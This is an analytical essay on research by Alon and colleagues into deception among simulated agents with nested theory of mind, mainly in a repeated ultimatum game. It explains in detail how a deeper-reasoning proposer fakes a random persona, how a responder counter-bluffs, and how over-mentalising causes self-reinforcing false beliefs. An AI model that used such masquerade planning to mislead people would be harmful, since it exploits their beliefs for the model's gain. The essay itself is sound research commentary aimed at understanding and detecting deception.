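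Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. The player gains 10 for finding the prize, loses 100 for meeting the tiger, and loses 1 for listening for a growl. It hears the growl from the correct door 85% of the time. With one move left, a player who is 90% sure where the tiger is expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 from opening the other door. Listening also yields −1, so the player should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure.

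In a two-player version of the tiger problem, the tiger moves to a random door whenever either player opens one. An ordinary POMDP treats the second player's actions as random events with fixed probabilities, so the first player can never learn anything about the second. An interactive POMDP includes the second player's goals and beliefs in the hidden state. The first player assigns probabilities to these as well as to the tiger's location, and updates them all together.

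The ultimatum game is simpler in one respect, because it has no tiger, and each player is uncertain only about the other.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that a player cannot read another's beliefs and can influence them only through actions that the other observes. A deceptive proposer can therefore mislead the responder only through its offers, which the responder sees and can refuse.

Alon and colleagues use softmax to model how players expect their partners to choose. Softmax gives some probability to every action the partner considers, so one mistake by a threshold proposer doesn't make the responder permanently rule out the proposer's true type. Under Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's original rule it would, because players assign zero probability to any action that isn't one of a rational partner's best.

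### Planning by sampling

*Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) explains that belief updating and planning depend on each other in an interactive POMDP. A DoM(2) responder can't tell how likely an offer is to come from a DoM(1) proposer without solving that proposer's planning problem. To plan, the proposer must in turn predict how its offers will change a responder's beliefs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi estimate that if a player considers up to *M* models at each level, planning at level *l* requires solving on the order of *M* to the power *l* ordinary POMDPs.

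Each of those problems can itself be large. With eleven possible offers and two possible answers, each round multiplies the number of possible histories by 22, which gives about 13 quadrillion histories after twelve rounds.

The DoM(1) and DoM(2) players therefore use IPOMCP, a planner that samples possible futures. In *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015) developed it from an algorithm for single decision-makers to analyse a ten-round trust game. Earlier studies of the game had been able to compute plans only two rounds ahead. To choose a move, the planner repeats the following steps many times.

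1. It draws one type of partner at random, in proportion to the player's current beliefs, and treats it as the true one for the length of one imagined game.
2. It plays the game forward. At points it has reached in earlier imagined games, it favours moves that have done well so far, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried.
3. When it reaches a new point, it finishes the game with a crude rule of thumb.
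4. It adds up the rewards and adjusts the average value of each move along the way.

The planner spends most of its simulations on promising lines of play and leaves most of the 13 quadrillion histories unexplored. Drawing a type at the start of each imagined game also saves computation, because the planner doesn't have to recalculate the player's own beliefs at each step. The averages are still correct because the planner draws likely types more often. The result is an estimate that improves with the number of imagined games, so a DoM(1) proposer's odd-looking offer might reflect sampling error as well as choice noise or strategy.

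### Why a player can't model a deeper partner

The DoM(0) responder can't include the DoM(1) proposer on its list, partly by definition. According to *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014), a level-*l* player's possible states combine the physical surroundings with models of the partner from level *l* − 1. The levels have to end somewhere, or the player would never finish its calculation.

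Adding the DoM(1) proposer to the responder's list of types would make the calculation endless. A model of this proposer contains a complete model of the responder, including that list, so the model would contain itself. A programmer could stop the loop by giving the inner copy of the responder the old, shorter list, but the outer responder would then be a DoM(2) player, which a DoM(3) proposer could model in turn.

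To play optimally against every possible partner, a player would have to model partners who model it completely. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this problem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and to the halting problem, which shows that no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. They conclude that a player of any finite depth may fail to predict a more sophisticated one. They also mention mathematical results suggesting that players might still get close to optimal play, but leave open whether these results apply to their framework.

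Alon and colleagues' claim in the 2026 paper that the weaker player's disadvantage is rooted in logic seems too strong for the ultimatum game. It follows from logic that no player can model every possible partner, but not that a DoM(0) responder must miss any particular trick. A proposer that opens with 0.5 and then always offers 0.1 follows a fixed rule that one can describe without mentioning beliefs. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* counts finite-state controllers, simple machines that move between a few internal states, among the models that don't involve beliefs or goals. A programmer could add one to the responder's list as a fourth type.

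The responder still wouldn't be safe, because a proposer who knew the new list could look for another pattern, though that pattern would have to be profitable too. How much a deeper proposer can gain therefore depends on which types the responder considers, and Alon and colleagues chose the three on its list.

### Assumptions and settings

The results also depend on the starting probabilities. A responder who gives a third of its initial probability to the random type is easy to persuade that a proposer is random. If it started at 1% instead, an opening offer of 0.5 at a noise of 0.1 would leave it only 7% sure that the proposer was random, compared with 80% when it starts at a third. The starting point matters much less at a noise of 0.01, where even an opening offer one step above the lowest would take the responder from 1% to about 95%. As in Kreps and Wilson's model of reputation, a small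 initial doubt can have a large effect, but here it does so only when the responder expects threshold proposers to make almost no mistakes.

Both players know these starting probabilities, the list of types and the amount of noise. If the proposer didn't know the starting probabilities, it would have to assign a probability to each set of beliefs the responder might hold, and it couldn't be sure what an offer would achieve. Alon and colleagues leave uncertainty about the list of types to future work.

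Types are also fixed for the whole game. The responder never considers that a proposer's type could change, so it still counts the opening offer as evidence in round 12. If it allowed for changes of type, it would gradually discount old evidence, and a generous opening offer would help the proposer less.

Every player above the lowest level assumes that its partner is exactly one level below it, except that the DoM(2) responder also considers a random proposer. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's framework lets a player consider partners at all lower levels, and mixing levels in this way is a possible remedy for over-mentalising.

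The settings of the three studies differ as follows. The opening-offer figures come from the softmax formula, with offers in steps of 0.1.

| | 2023 pilot | 2024 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Choice noise | 0.05 | 0.01, with a variant at 1.0 | 0.1 |
| How often a threshold proposer opens with its lowest offer | 86% | Practically always; 14% in the variant | 63% |
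| Proposer thresholds | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Responder thresholds | 0 | 0 and 0.35 | 0 |
| Deepest player | DoM(2) responder | DoM(2) responder | DoM(1) proposer |
| Number of runs | Not listed in the 2024 appendix | 20 for each pairing | 50 or 20 for each setting of the defence |

The settings for the pilot by Alon and colleagues come from the appendix to the 2024 paper. The main text describes the pilot's proposer thresholds as different, but the appendix lists the same two. For the 2026 study, the text reports 50 runs for each combination of the defence's two sensitivity settings, but the caption of the results figure reports averages over 20.

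The noise setting matters most when comparing the studies. At a setting of 1.0, a threshold proposer opens with its lowest offer 14% of the time and a random proposer does so 9% of the time, so a responder can learn very little from one offer, however deeply it reasons.

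## A responder who models simple proposers, and the proposer who deceives it

In each round, the DoM(0) responder has to judge whether refusing an offer will raise the next one. Refusing raises a threshold proposer's next offer but has no effect on a random proposer's. Alon and colleagues match this responder first with the simple proposers it models, against which it does well, and then with a DoM(1) proposer that can predict the responder's beliefs.

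### Telling the simple proposers apart

In the 2024 study, the first offer usually reveals the proposer's type. Threshold proposers almost always open with 0, while a random proposer opens with a different offer ten times out of eleven. After an opening offer of 0, the responder assigns only a 4% probability to the proposer being random, but the next offer from a random proposer that opened with 0 will probably reveal its type. Alon and colleagues found that the responder took about two rounds on average to recognise a random proposer.

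Against a random proposer, the responder then accepts any offer that meets its threshold. With a threshold of 0 it accepts every offer, and with a threshold of 0.35 it refuses only the four lowest.

With a threshold proposer, the responder refuses offers in order to push them up, and they climb from 0 to 0.5 over the first six rounds.

The table below shows what a responder with a threshold of 0 would earn over twelve rounds by following each of a few fixed plans. The figures are arithmetic for players who never make errors, not simulation results. In these calculations, threshold proposers open with 0 and add 0.1 after each refusal until they reach their limit.

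| Responder's plan | Random proposer | Proposer with a threshold of 0.5 | Proposer with a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse anything below 0.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Refuse anything below 0.5 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Refuse anything below 0.6 | 4.4 | 0 | 3.6 |

Accepting everything is the best plan against a random proposer and the worst against a threshold proposer. Holding out for 0.5 against a random proposer gives up about 1.1 units, while accepting everything from a threshold proposer gives up 3.5. A responder that had to choose between these two plans at the start should hold out unless it was at least 76% sure that the proposer was random. The simulated responder does better than any fixed plan because it can wait for the first offer or two before deciding.

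The table also helps explain where the responder stops refusing. Alon and colleagues report that a responder with a threshold of 0 settles for 0.5. When the offer reaches 0.5, the responder still can't tell whether the proposer's threshold is 0.1 or 0.5. If it is 0.1, refusing once more would gain the responder 0.1 over the rest of the game. If it is 0.5, the next offer will be 0.5 again and the responder will have lost a round's income. Since the two thresholds are equally likely, the responder should accept 0.5.

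A responder with a threshold of 0.35 demands more, even though it faces the same uncertainty. An offer of 0.5 is worth only 0.15 to it, so it loses little by refusing. If the proposer turns out to have a threshold of 0.1, the responder gets a payoff of 1.8 by waiting for 0.8 (four rounds at 0.45 above its threshold) and 1.05 by settling for 0.5.

How long a responder should hold out also depends on the length of the game, as Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting and Deterring Manipulation in a Cognitive Hierarchy*, the first preprint of the 2026 paper. In a six-round game with the same proposers, a responder with a threshold of 0 would do best to settle for 0.3.

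### Pretending to be random

The DoM(1) proposer can predict that the responder will refuse low offers from a threshold proposer and accept them from a random one, so it does best by appearing random.

In the 2024 simulations, the DoM(1) proposer opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4. Because the responder expects a threshold proposer to open with 0, it concludes that the proposer is random. The proposer then drops to the lowest offer the responder will accept and repeats it for the rest of the game. For a responder with a threshold of 0, that offer is 0.1, since an offer of 0 gives it no reason to accept.

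If the proposer offers 0.4 once and then 0.1 eleven times, the responder ends with 1.5 units and the proposer with 10.5. Had the proposer behaved like an ordinary threshold proposer, the responder would have held out for 0.5, and each would have ended with 3.5. To disguise itself, the proposer gives up 0.3 in the first round by offering 0.4 instead of 0.1, and it ends the game with 7 more units than it would have earned as a threshold proposer.

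An opening offer of 0.1 would have given away even less, and at this low level of noise it already makes the responder 99.9% sure that the proposer is random. The proposer may open more generously because it doesn't know whether the responder's threshold is 0 or 0.35. Both kinds of responder accept 0.4, but only the one with a threshold of 0 accepts 0.1. By a rough calculation, a proposer with a threshold of 0.1 expects a total payoff of 7.55 if it opens with 0.1 and 7.40 if it opens with 0.4 and tries 0.1 next. This difference may be within the planner's sampling error, which could explain why the opening offer varied.

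The responder with a threshold of 0.35 also believes that the proposer is random, but it refuses any offer below its threshold, whoever makes it. Convincing it that refusals are pointless therefore doesn't make it accept 0.1, and the proposer has to keep offering it 0.4. As a result, it collects about four times as much money per round as the responder who accepts anything.

Alon and colleagues say the disguise is meant to instill a sense of powerlessness in the responder. A proposer can therefore exploit a responder without persuading it that the proposer is fair.

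### How long the false belief lasts

To explain why the disguise holds, Alon and colleagues note that a random proposer is equally likely to make any sequence of offers, so a run of 0.1s is no less likely than a more varied run. That is correct, but Bayesian updating also depends on how likely a threshold proposer is to make the same offers, which depends heavily on choice noise.

The next table shows the probability the responder assigns to the proposer being random. The responder starts with a probability of one third for each type on its list, and the proposer offers 0.4, then 0.1 repeatedly. The figures are calculated using each study's published rules, including the 2026 rule that a threshold proposer never offers 0.

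| Round and offer | Noise 0.01, responder accepts everything | Noise 0.1, responder accepts everything | Noise 0.1, responder refuses the opening offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: 0.4 | Over 99.9% | 59% | 59% |
| Round 2: 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 17% | 100% |
| Round 3: 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 2% | 100% |
| Round 4: 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 0.2% | 100% |

At a noise of 0.01, the responder keeps its false belief that the proposer is random. A threshold proposer would almost never open with 0.4, and after an acceptance it would lower its offer to 0, not to 0.1. Each further offer of 0.1 that the responder accepts multiplies the odds in favour of "random" by about 2,000. Even if threshold proposers could not offer 0, the opening offer would be such strong evidence for "random" that the responder would still favour it until round 12.

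At a noise of 0.1, which the 2026 paper uses, an opening offer of 0.4 is a much more common mistake, and a threshold proposer makes it about 3% of the time. If the responder accepts, a threshold proposer would probably drop to 0.1. If the responder accepts again, it would repeat 0.1 because it has no other offer left to make. A random proposer would repeat 0.1 only one time in eleven, so the responder's belief that the proposer is random falls sharply by round 3.

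This does not match the run plotted in the 2026 paper by Alon and colleagues, where the responder considers "random" the most likely type in all twelve rounds. Even if the proposer opened by giving away the whole unit and then offered 0.1 each time, the responder's belief in "random" would still fall to about 41% by round 4.

Letting threshold proposers offer 0 doesn't remove the mismatch either. The preprint by Alon and colleagues describes these proposers' first offer as always 0, although its formula excludes that offer. With 0 included, the responder's probability for "random" would fall from 80% to 60%, 34% and 15% over the first four rounds. The responder would believe the proposer is random for longer, but would still stop believing it well before the end of the game.

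The published plot would fit the written rules if the responder refused the opening offer of 0.4. That refusal would raise a threshold proposer's lower bound to 0.4, so such a proposer could not offer 0.1 in round 2. When the responder receives that offer, it permanently rules out both threshold types.

At this level of noise, a responder who assigns a 41% probability to the two threshold types should refuse the offer of 0.4. If a threshold proposer made that offer by mistake, accepting would cap all later offers at 0.4, and the responder could earn about 3.6 in total. Refusing would bring offers of at least 0.5 for the remaining eleven rounds, worth 5.5. If the proposer is random, the responder loses only 0.4 by refusing.

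Refusing an offer is the natural way to test whether the proposer responds to refusals, but a deceptive proposer can mislead the responder by lowering its next offer instead of raising it. The responder takes this as proof that it has no influence, accepts 0.1 for eleven rounds, and ends with 1.1 units, less than if it had never tested the proposer.

### How much the deceiver gains

Alon and colleagues estimate that a deceiver with a threshold of 0.1 keeps on average 40% more than the responder expects, and one with a threshold of 0.5 keeps 70% more. A responder who is sure that the proposer is random expects an even split on average. If it accepts every offer, the two percentages correspond to average offers of 0.3 and 0.15. The idealised sequence of one 0.4 and eleven 0.1s would give the deceiver 75% more than the responder expected, so the simulated deceivers kept somewhat less than in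 that sequence.

Noise may be part of the reason. At a noise setting of 0.1, even a fully convinced responder mistakenly refuses an offer of 0.1 about 27% of the time, but an offer of 0.2 only 12% of the time. A proposer with a threshold of 0.1 has more to lose from a failed agreement and expects a slightly higher payoff from offering 0.2 (0.62 per round, against 0.58). For a proposer with a threshold of 0.5, offering 0.1 is still better. This difference agrees with the direction of the estimates, but steady offers of 0.2 would mean keeping 60% more than expected, not 40%.

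These percentages measure how far the outcome fell short of what the responder wrongly expected. In the idealised game, the deceived responder earns less than half of the 3.5 or 4 units it could have won from a threshold proposer.

### Four conditions for deception

In the 2026 paper, Alon and colleagues call their four conditions necessary for deception. They do not claim that the conditions are sufficient together, but they then use them as a definition.

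The gain condition requires the deceptive policy to be worth at least as much to the deceiver as any other policy. The masquerade meets this condition in the idealised game, where it earns 10.5 units instead of 3.5. But every optimal policy meets it, honest or not, so it does little to separate deception from good planning. It also stops some failed attempts from counting as deception. If a proposer tries to look random, miscalculates and earns less than it could have earned honestly, it has not met the condition, whatever the responder came to believe.

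The **false belief** condition requires the victim, for some part of the game, to consider a wrong type at least as probable as the deceiver's true type. Taken literally, every DoM(1) proposer would satisfy this in every round, because the responder's list of possible types contains no DoM(1) proposers, so the responder gives the true type zero probability. Alon and colleagues avoid this problem by separating the deceiver's *persona*, here its threshold, from its beliefs. The condition is then met if the responder thinks "random" is at least as likely as the proposer's real threshold.

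The words "at least" still make the condition very easy to meet. The responder starts with equal probabilities for all three types, so a wrong type is as probable as the right one before anyone moves. Alon and colleagues use a stricter comparison to test their simulation, in which "random" must be more probable than the alternatives. The masquerade passes even at a noise of 0.1 with a responder who accepts everything, because the false belief doesn't have to last beyond the first round.

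The false belief must cause **harm** by leading the victim to act in a way that is bad for the victim and good for the deceiver. Alon and colleagues measure this harm as *regret*, the difference between the victim's reward and the reward of a responder deep enough to detect the bluff. For a DoM(0) victim, that responder is DoM(2).

Their formula compares the two rewards one round at a time, which works badly for refusals. If the offer is 0.1, the deceived responder accepts and gets 0.1, while a wiser one might refuse and get 0, so the deceived responder appears to do better. The wiser responder comes out ahead only later, when its refusals have led to better offers, so the harm shows up only when rewards are added up over the whole game.

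The victim can't know what a deeper responder would have earned, so Alon and colleagues instead compare the reward received with the reward expected. This works here because the deceiver makes the responder expect too much, but it would miss a deceiver that made the responder expect too little.

**Non-detection** requires the deceiver to reason more deeply than the victim, so that the victim can't interpret its moves as deceptive. The DoM(1) proposer does this by construction. However, greater depth isn't necessary for deceiving someone, and it doesn't guarantee that the deception goes unnoticed. In poker, which Alon and colleagues give as the canonical example of deception in a zero-sum game, players regularly bluff opponents who know about bluffing and reason just as deeply. A shallow victim might also notice that a long run of low offers is unlikely from a random proposer, even without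 understanding what the proposer is doing.

### Is strategic rejection deceptive?

Alon and colleagues also count strategic rejection against a threshold proposer as deception. It clearly meets the condition on gain, because holding out earns the responder 3.5 units instead of 0, and it meets the condition on depth, because a DoM(0) responder is one level above a DoM(−1) proposer. It is less clear that the proposer is harmed. The proposer keeps 3.5 units when it could have kept all 12 from a responder who accepted every offer, but nobody has shown that a wiser proposer could have got this responder to accept every offer without a disguise.

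The main obstacle is the condition on false beliefs, which requires the victim to assign one probability to a wrong type and another to the true one, but a threshold proposer assigns no probabilities. Nothing in the model requires us to read the proposer's lower bound as a rough belief about what the responder will accept, since the proposer would follow the same rule if a coin toss had produced a refusal. The reading is still possible, because after a refusal of 0.1 the proposer acts as if the responder would never accept 0.1, although the responder would accept it in the last round.

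In the paper's appendix, Alon and colleagues define *manipulation* as changing another agent's behaviour for one's own benefit, and *deception* as manipulation that works through false beliefs. Their example of manipulation is a trickster who pushes a coin into a vending machine on the end of a rod, gets a can of soda and pulls the coin back out. The trickster has learned to exploit the machine's mechanism, and the machine has no beliefs about the trickster. A threshold proposer is much closer to the machine than to a deceived person, so by their distinction, strategic rejection against this proposer is manipulation without deception.

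The same refusals can be deceptive when the proposer has beliefs about the responder. A DoM(1) proposer tries to infer the responder's threshold, so a DoM(2) responder with a threshold of 0 refuses low offers to pass for one with a threshold of 0.35.

### If no proposer were random

The responder is easy to deceive partly because its list of proposer types includes one that it can't influence. Alon and colleagues argue that removing this type would not end deception. The deceiver only needs the list to include some type that the responder treats more favourably than the deceiver's true type.

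If the list contained only the two threshold proposers, a DoM(1) proposer with a threshold of 0.1 could pretend that its threshold was 0.5. It would raise its offers to 0.5 as usual and refuse to go higher. This would gain it nothing against a responder with a threshold of 0 in the idealised game, because that responder settles for 0.5 anyway.

The trick would work on a responder that has a threshold of 0.35 and would otherwise hold out for 0.8. It would refuse an offer of 0.5 once, then accept the same offer in each of the last six rounds, starting in round 7. The proposer would keep a total of 3 units instead of 0.8, and the responder's payoff above its threshold would fall from 1.8 to 0.9. But the responder would get the 0.5 it expected in each of those rounds, so the 2026 paper's practical measure of harm would show no shortfall.

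This disguise is much less profitable than pretending to be random. The responder still refuses offers for six rounds, and the proposer still ends up giving away half of each unit. If it passed for random, the same proposer could offer this responder 0.4 from the start and keep about 7 units, because the responder would have no reason to refuse anything above its threshold.

The random type also gives every possible offer some probability, so the responder can always update its beliefs. Without it, a proposer could make an offer that neither threshold type would ever make, such as repeating a refused offer under the 2026 rules. That offer would have zero probability, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, and researchers would have to decide what the responder should believe.

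In other games, too, a deceiver doesn't need to look random. In the appendix to the 2026 paper, Alon and colleagues simulate a zero-sum game in which one player chooses a row of a payoff table and the other chooses a column. There are two possible tables. The row player may know which one is in use, but the column player doesn't. A simple row player who knows chooses the row with the higher average payoff, which reveals the table to the column player. The column player can then pick the column where it loses nothing.

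A DoM(1) row player opens with the row that would be better in the other table. The column player infers the wrong table and picks a column that loses it 4 points. On average, the row player's reward exceeded the column player's by 7 points. The deceiver imitates another well-informed player, and this deception is easier to maintain than one in the ultimatum game, where the responder sees every low offer as it arrives, because neither player learns its payoffs until the end.

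In *Mindgames*, a talk at MIT, Dayan (2023) gives an example closer to everyday bargaining. A buyer walks through a shop and takes either an apple or an orange. The fruit is free, so the only drawback is the walking distance. A seller watches and then sets prices for a second round, in which the buyer has to pay. If the buyer walks a long way for the orange, the seller learns that the buyer values oranges and charges more for them.

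A buyer who reasons one step further than the seller takes the apple when it is close by, even if they much prefer oranges. They give up a better fruit in the first round to avoid a higher price in the second, much as the deceptive proposer gives up part of a unit to avoid refusals later. A seller who reasons one step beyond that buyer realises that any clever buyer would take a nearby apple, so the seller learns nothing from the choice and doesn't change the prices. Dayan found that further steps of reasoning barely changed how either of them behaved.

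## The responder who expects deception

The DoM(2) responder can simulate a DoM(1) proposer's whole calculation, so it predicts how such a proposer would try to deceive it. This helps when the proposer really is DoM(1). With simpler proposers, the same depth of reasoning leads to two mistakes, one causing a small loss and the other a large one.

### Answering one disguise with another

In the 2024 simulations by Alon and colleagues, the DoM(2) responder recognized the proposer's deception and deceived it in return. Although the responder's threshold was 0, it refused low offers so that it would appear to have a threshold of 0.35.

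At a noise of 0.01, one refusal should be enough to take the proposer from 50% to near certainty that the responder's threshold is 0.35. The proposer thinks it faces a DoM(0) responder who has been fooled by the masquerade. If that responder's threshold were 0, it would refuse an offer of 0.1 only by mistake, about once in 22,000 times, whereas at 0.35 it would practically always refuse. After the refusal, the proposer therefore has to offer 0.4 to get an agreement.

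Suppose the proposer first offers 0.4, then offers 0.1, which the responder rejects, and then offers 0.4 for the remaining ten rounds. The responder ends with 4.4 units and the proposer with 6.6. The DoM(0) responder, who accepted everything, ended with 1.5 units, and the proposer with 10.5.

Alon and colleagues found that the refusals mainly affected the proposer with a threshold of 0.5, because the one with a threshold of 0.1 was already making better offers. The payoffs may explain this difference. If a proposer thinks the two responder thresholds are equally likely, an offer of 0.1 has an even chance of being accepted and an offer of 0.4 is sure to be accepted. Looking one round ahead, a proposer with a threshold of 0.1 expects 0.4 from the low offer and 0.5 from the high one. A proposer with a threshold of 0.5 expects 0.2 from the low offer and 0.1 from the high one, so it makes the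 low offer.

The responder still earns less than the proposer. Alon and colleagues attribute this to the proposer's built-in advantage, since it never has to offer more than 0.4. But that limit comes from the list of responder types the proposer considers. The highest threshold on the list is 0.35, so an offer of 0.4 satisfies every type, and the proposer would treat a refusal as a mistake. If the list had included a threshold of 0.45, the same trick might have won offers of 0.5, at least from a proposer with a threshold of 0.1.

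### When it pays to ignore a signal

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) models the buyer and seller from Dayan's talk, and scepticism is useful there too. The buyer's values for the apple and the orange add up to 10, as do the two walking distances and the two prices. If the apple is 8 steps away and the orange 2, a naive buyer who walks to the apple must value it at 8 or more, so a trusting seller prices it just below 8.

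The DoM(1) buyer bluffs by taking the apple whenever it is no more than 2 steps away, so the DoM(2) seller ignores the choice at those distances. But if the buyer takes the apple when the orange is closer, the seller treats this as very strong evidence, because a bluffer would have taken the orange.

Alon and colleagues measure the seller's scepticism with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how far an observation has moved someone's probabilities. It is 0 if they haven't moved, and about 1.6 for a seller who starts with every value from 0 to 10 equally likely and narrows the range to 8–10. For the wary seller, it is close to 0 after choices that take the buyer little effort. A buyer one level deeper manages only small deceptions, mostly when the two fruits are about equally far away.

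By the same standard, an opening offer of 0.4 in the ultimatum game deserves little trust, because the proposer gives up far less by making it than it gains from the deception. However, the seller sets its prices once and the game ends with the buyer's next purchase, whereas the responder has eleven more rounds to play. If the proposer reacts to refusals, the responder's answers determine which later offers it receives.

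### Slow to believe in chance

A random proposer sometimes makes the same offers as a deceiver, so the DoM(2) responder needs more evidence to conclude that the offers are random. Alon and colleagues report that this took about five rounds on average, compared with two for the DoM(0) responder. In the pilot, they counted a proposer as recognised once the responder was 99% sure.

Five rounds is longer than the masquerade alone would explain. A deceiver opens with at most 0.4 and then lowers its offers, while a random proposer offers 0.6 or more five times in eleven, so the first such offer takes 2.2 rounds on average. With noise of 0.01, that offer should be enough to tell the two apart. The responder may be slower because it uses a sampling planner to predict what a DoM(1) proposer would do, and rough predictions would make a high offer weaker evidence.

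The delay shouldn't cost much. Suppose the responder refuses every offer below 0.4 until it is sure. Against a random proposer, this gives up about 0.05 units per round on average, so three extra rounds of suspicion cost 0.16 units out of the 6 the responder can expect over the whole game. However, Alon and colleagues report that the DoM(2) responder lost money to random proposers in the pilot, and they call its behaviour there irrationally paranoid. The more serious losses in the 2024 study came from a different mistake.

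### A belief that protects itself

The simple threshold proposer isn't on the DoM(2) responder's list. When the responder meets one, the following happens.

1. The proposer opens with 0. A DoM(1) proposer would hardly ever do this, because the offer would mark it as a threshold proposer and invite a refusal. A random proposer opens with 0 one time in eleven, so the responder concludes that the proposer is random.
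2. Refusing a random proposer's offer can't improve the next one. The responder therefore plans to accept anything above its own threshold.
3. Each acceptance lowers the proposer's upper bound, so the offers stay low.
4. Because the responder doesn't refuse, it never finds out that refusing would have raised the offers. Its belief survives, and it goes on accepting.

For a responder with a threshold of 0, accepting the opening offer of 0 and refusing it are worth the same, so it accepts about half the time. If it accepts, the proposer's upper bound drops to 0 and the responder earns nothing in the game. If it refuses, the next offer is 0.1. The responder learns nothing from this rise, since a random proposer's next offer would be above 0 ten times in eleven. It accepts 0.1 for the remaining eleven rounds and ends with 1.1 units. The shallower DoM(0) responder would have held out for 0.5 and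 earned 3.5.

By a rough calculation, no number of repeated offers of 0.1 in a twelve-round game would make the responder suspect a DoM(1) proposer. The repeats do point to one, since a DoM(1) proposer that had settled on 0.1 would repeat it almost every time, while a random proposer would do so only one time in eleven. But at a noise of 0.01, the first two offers are so unlikely to come from a DoM(1) proposer that the repeats can't make up for them. A change of mind would come too late anyway, because the proposer's upper bound never rises again once the responder has accepted 0.1.

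Alon and colleagues emphasise that the responder avoids the evidence that could correct it. It matters at least as much that the responder's list of possible proposers leaves out the simple threshold proposer. Under the rules as written, a responder with a threshold of 0.35 refuses offers of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 as too low, so it does see better offers follow its refusals. But it can't conclude that it faces a simple threshold proposer, because it can only choose between a random proposer and a DoM(1) proposer. In either case it should settle for 0.4. Its payoff above its threshold is then 0.4 over the whole game, while the DoM(0) responder gets 1.8 or 0.9, depending on the proposer's threshold.

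The DoM(2) responder has a model of the simple threshold proposer, but it is nested two levels down, where the responder uses it to work out what a DoM(1) proposer thinks a DoM(0) responder expects. Alon and colleagues remark that the DoM(2) responder could exploit the simple proposer, and they describe its failure to do so as a form of helplessness.

### How well "paranoia" fits

Alon and colleagues present these results as a possible mechanism behind paranoia. In their account, a person who reasons too deeply comes to believe that an innocent partner is maliciously trying to trick them, and so loses money.

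The responder's slow recognition of a random proposer fits this description fairly well. It suspects a strategy where there is none and gives up the suspicion later than a shallower player would, though it loses little as a result.

The responder loses most of its income by accepting 0.1 from a threshold proposer round after round. It believes that the offers are random and that nothing it does will change them, so this mistake doesn't come from suspicion. It also accepts more offers than the DoM(0) responder would, so it would seem the more trusting of the two if we measured trust by acceptance. Alon and colleagues wrote of lost trust in the pilot, but in this pairing the responder loses reward by accepting too readily.

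Alon and colleagues illustrate over-mentalising with a friend who fails to return a wave. The friend may not have seen you, but if you reason more deeply, you may suspect that they saw you and ignored you, or even followed you to that street to upset you. The responder's slowness to recognise a random proposer resembles these suspicions. The costly mistake is more like giving up because you've decided that nothing you do could make the friend wave.

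There is still a good argument for treating the two mistakes together. Both happen because the responder assumes that any proposer with a purpose must be sophisticated, and Alon and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold proposer's low offers look random. They also connect the loop to the clinical observation that people with persecutory delusions tend to resist evidence against their beliefs. In the simulation, ordinary Bayesian updating produces this resistance without any special bias, because the responder's list of possible proposer types leaves out the true one and its plan doesn't test its belief.

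Alon and colleagues claim more broadly that paranoia may come from too much reasoning about other minds, whereas many psychologists have looked for a deficit in it. Clinicians describe something similar in borderline personality disorder, where patients may draw overly elaborate conclusions from slight social cues. But the simulations involve no patients, and they show only that reasoning too deeply about a partner can produce false beliefs and losses in one game. Alon and colleagues also list other possible contributors to paranoia, including inflexible expectations about partners and heightened sensitivity to social events, and they propose experiments with people to test the theory.

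Alon, Barnby and colleagues suggest a rival explanation in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024), an earlier version of the 2026 paper. A person might be too quick to sense that a partner's behaviour is odd, and so see deception everywhere without reasoning deeply about anyone. This would explain suspicion more directly than the loop does, since such a person is reacting to a feeling that something is wrong.

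### When everyone makes more mistakes

Alon and colleagues repeated the 2024 simulations with the choice noise raised from 0.01 to 1.0. The DoM(0) responder could barely distinguish the proposers. An opening offer of 0 lowered its probability that the proposer was random from 33% to only 24%, and an offer of the whole unit raised it to only 46%. The DoM(1) proposer still deceived this responder into believing it was random, but the responder was less certain.

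The DoM(2) responder made a new mistake when it took a truly random proposer for an error-prone DoM(1) proposer with a threshold of 0.1. The random proposer's offers were too high on average to suggest a threshold of 0.5.

Under the second belief, which Alon and colleagues call benign, the responder thinks the proposer has a strategy but attributes its odd offers to clumsiness. When noise is low, players nearly always do what they intend, so a random-looking offer from a DoM(1) proposer must be a deliberate trick. Alon and colleagues conclude that ambiguous behaviour and a belief that the behaviour is intended are each necessary for suspicion, and together sufficient.

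This idea is sensible, since people rarely resent an odd remark from someone they know to be clumsy with words, but the two sets of simulations don't establish it. Raising the noise makes the proposer's behaviour more ambiguous and also makes it look less intentional, so one can't tell which change matters. The players also always know the true amount of noise. A better test would keep the proposer's behaviour the same and vary only how much noise the responder expects.

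"Benign" is also an interpretation, because the responder has beliefs only about the proposer's type, and no variable represents malice. The responder is worse at recognising the random proposer in the noisy game. At low noise it succeeds after about five rounds, but at high noise it ends up wrongly attributing a strategy to the proposer.

### Choosing how deeply to reason

To avoid these mistakes, Alon and colleagues suggest that a player consider partners of several depths at once, instead of only the depth directly below its own.

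This idea comes from *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004). In its model, players at step 0 choose at random. Players at each higher step assume that everyone else is at a lower step, in proportions that follow a truncated Poisson distribution. An average of about 1.5 steps fits the results of nearly 100 games.

In the ultimatum game, if simple proposers count as step 0 and DoM(1) proposers as step 2, an average of 1.5 steps gives the responder starting probabilities of about 47% for simple proposers and 53% for DoM(1) proposers. If the responder divides the 47% equally between a random proposer and the two threshold proposers, and the noise is 0.01, an opening offer of 0 would make it about 96% sure that it faced a simple threshold proposer. It would start refusing, as a DoM(0) responder does, so the loop would never begin.

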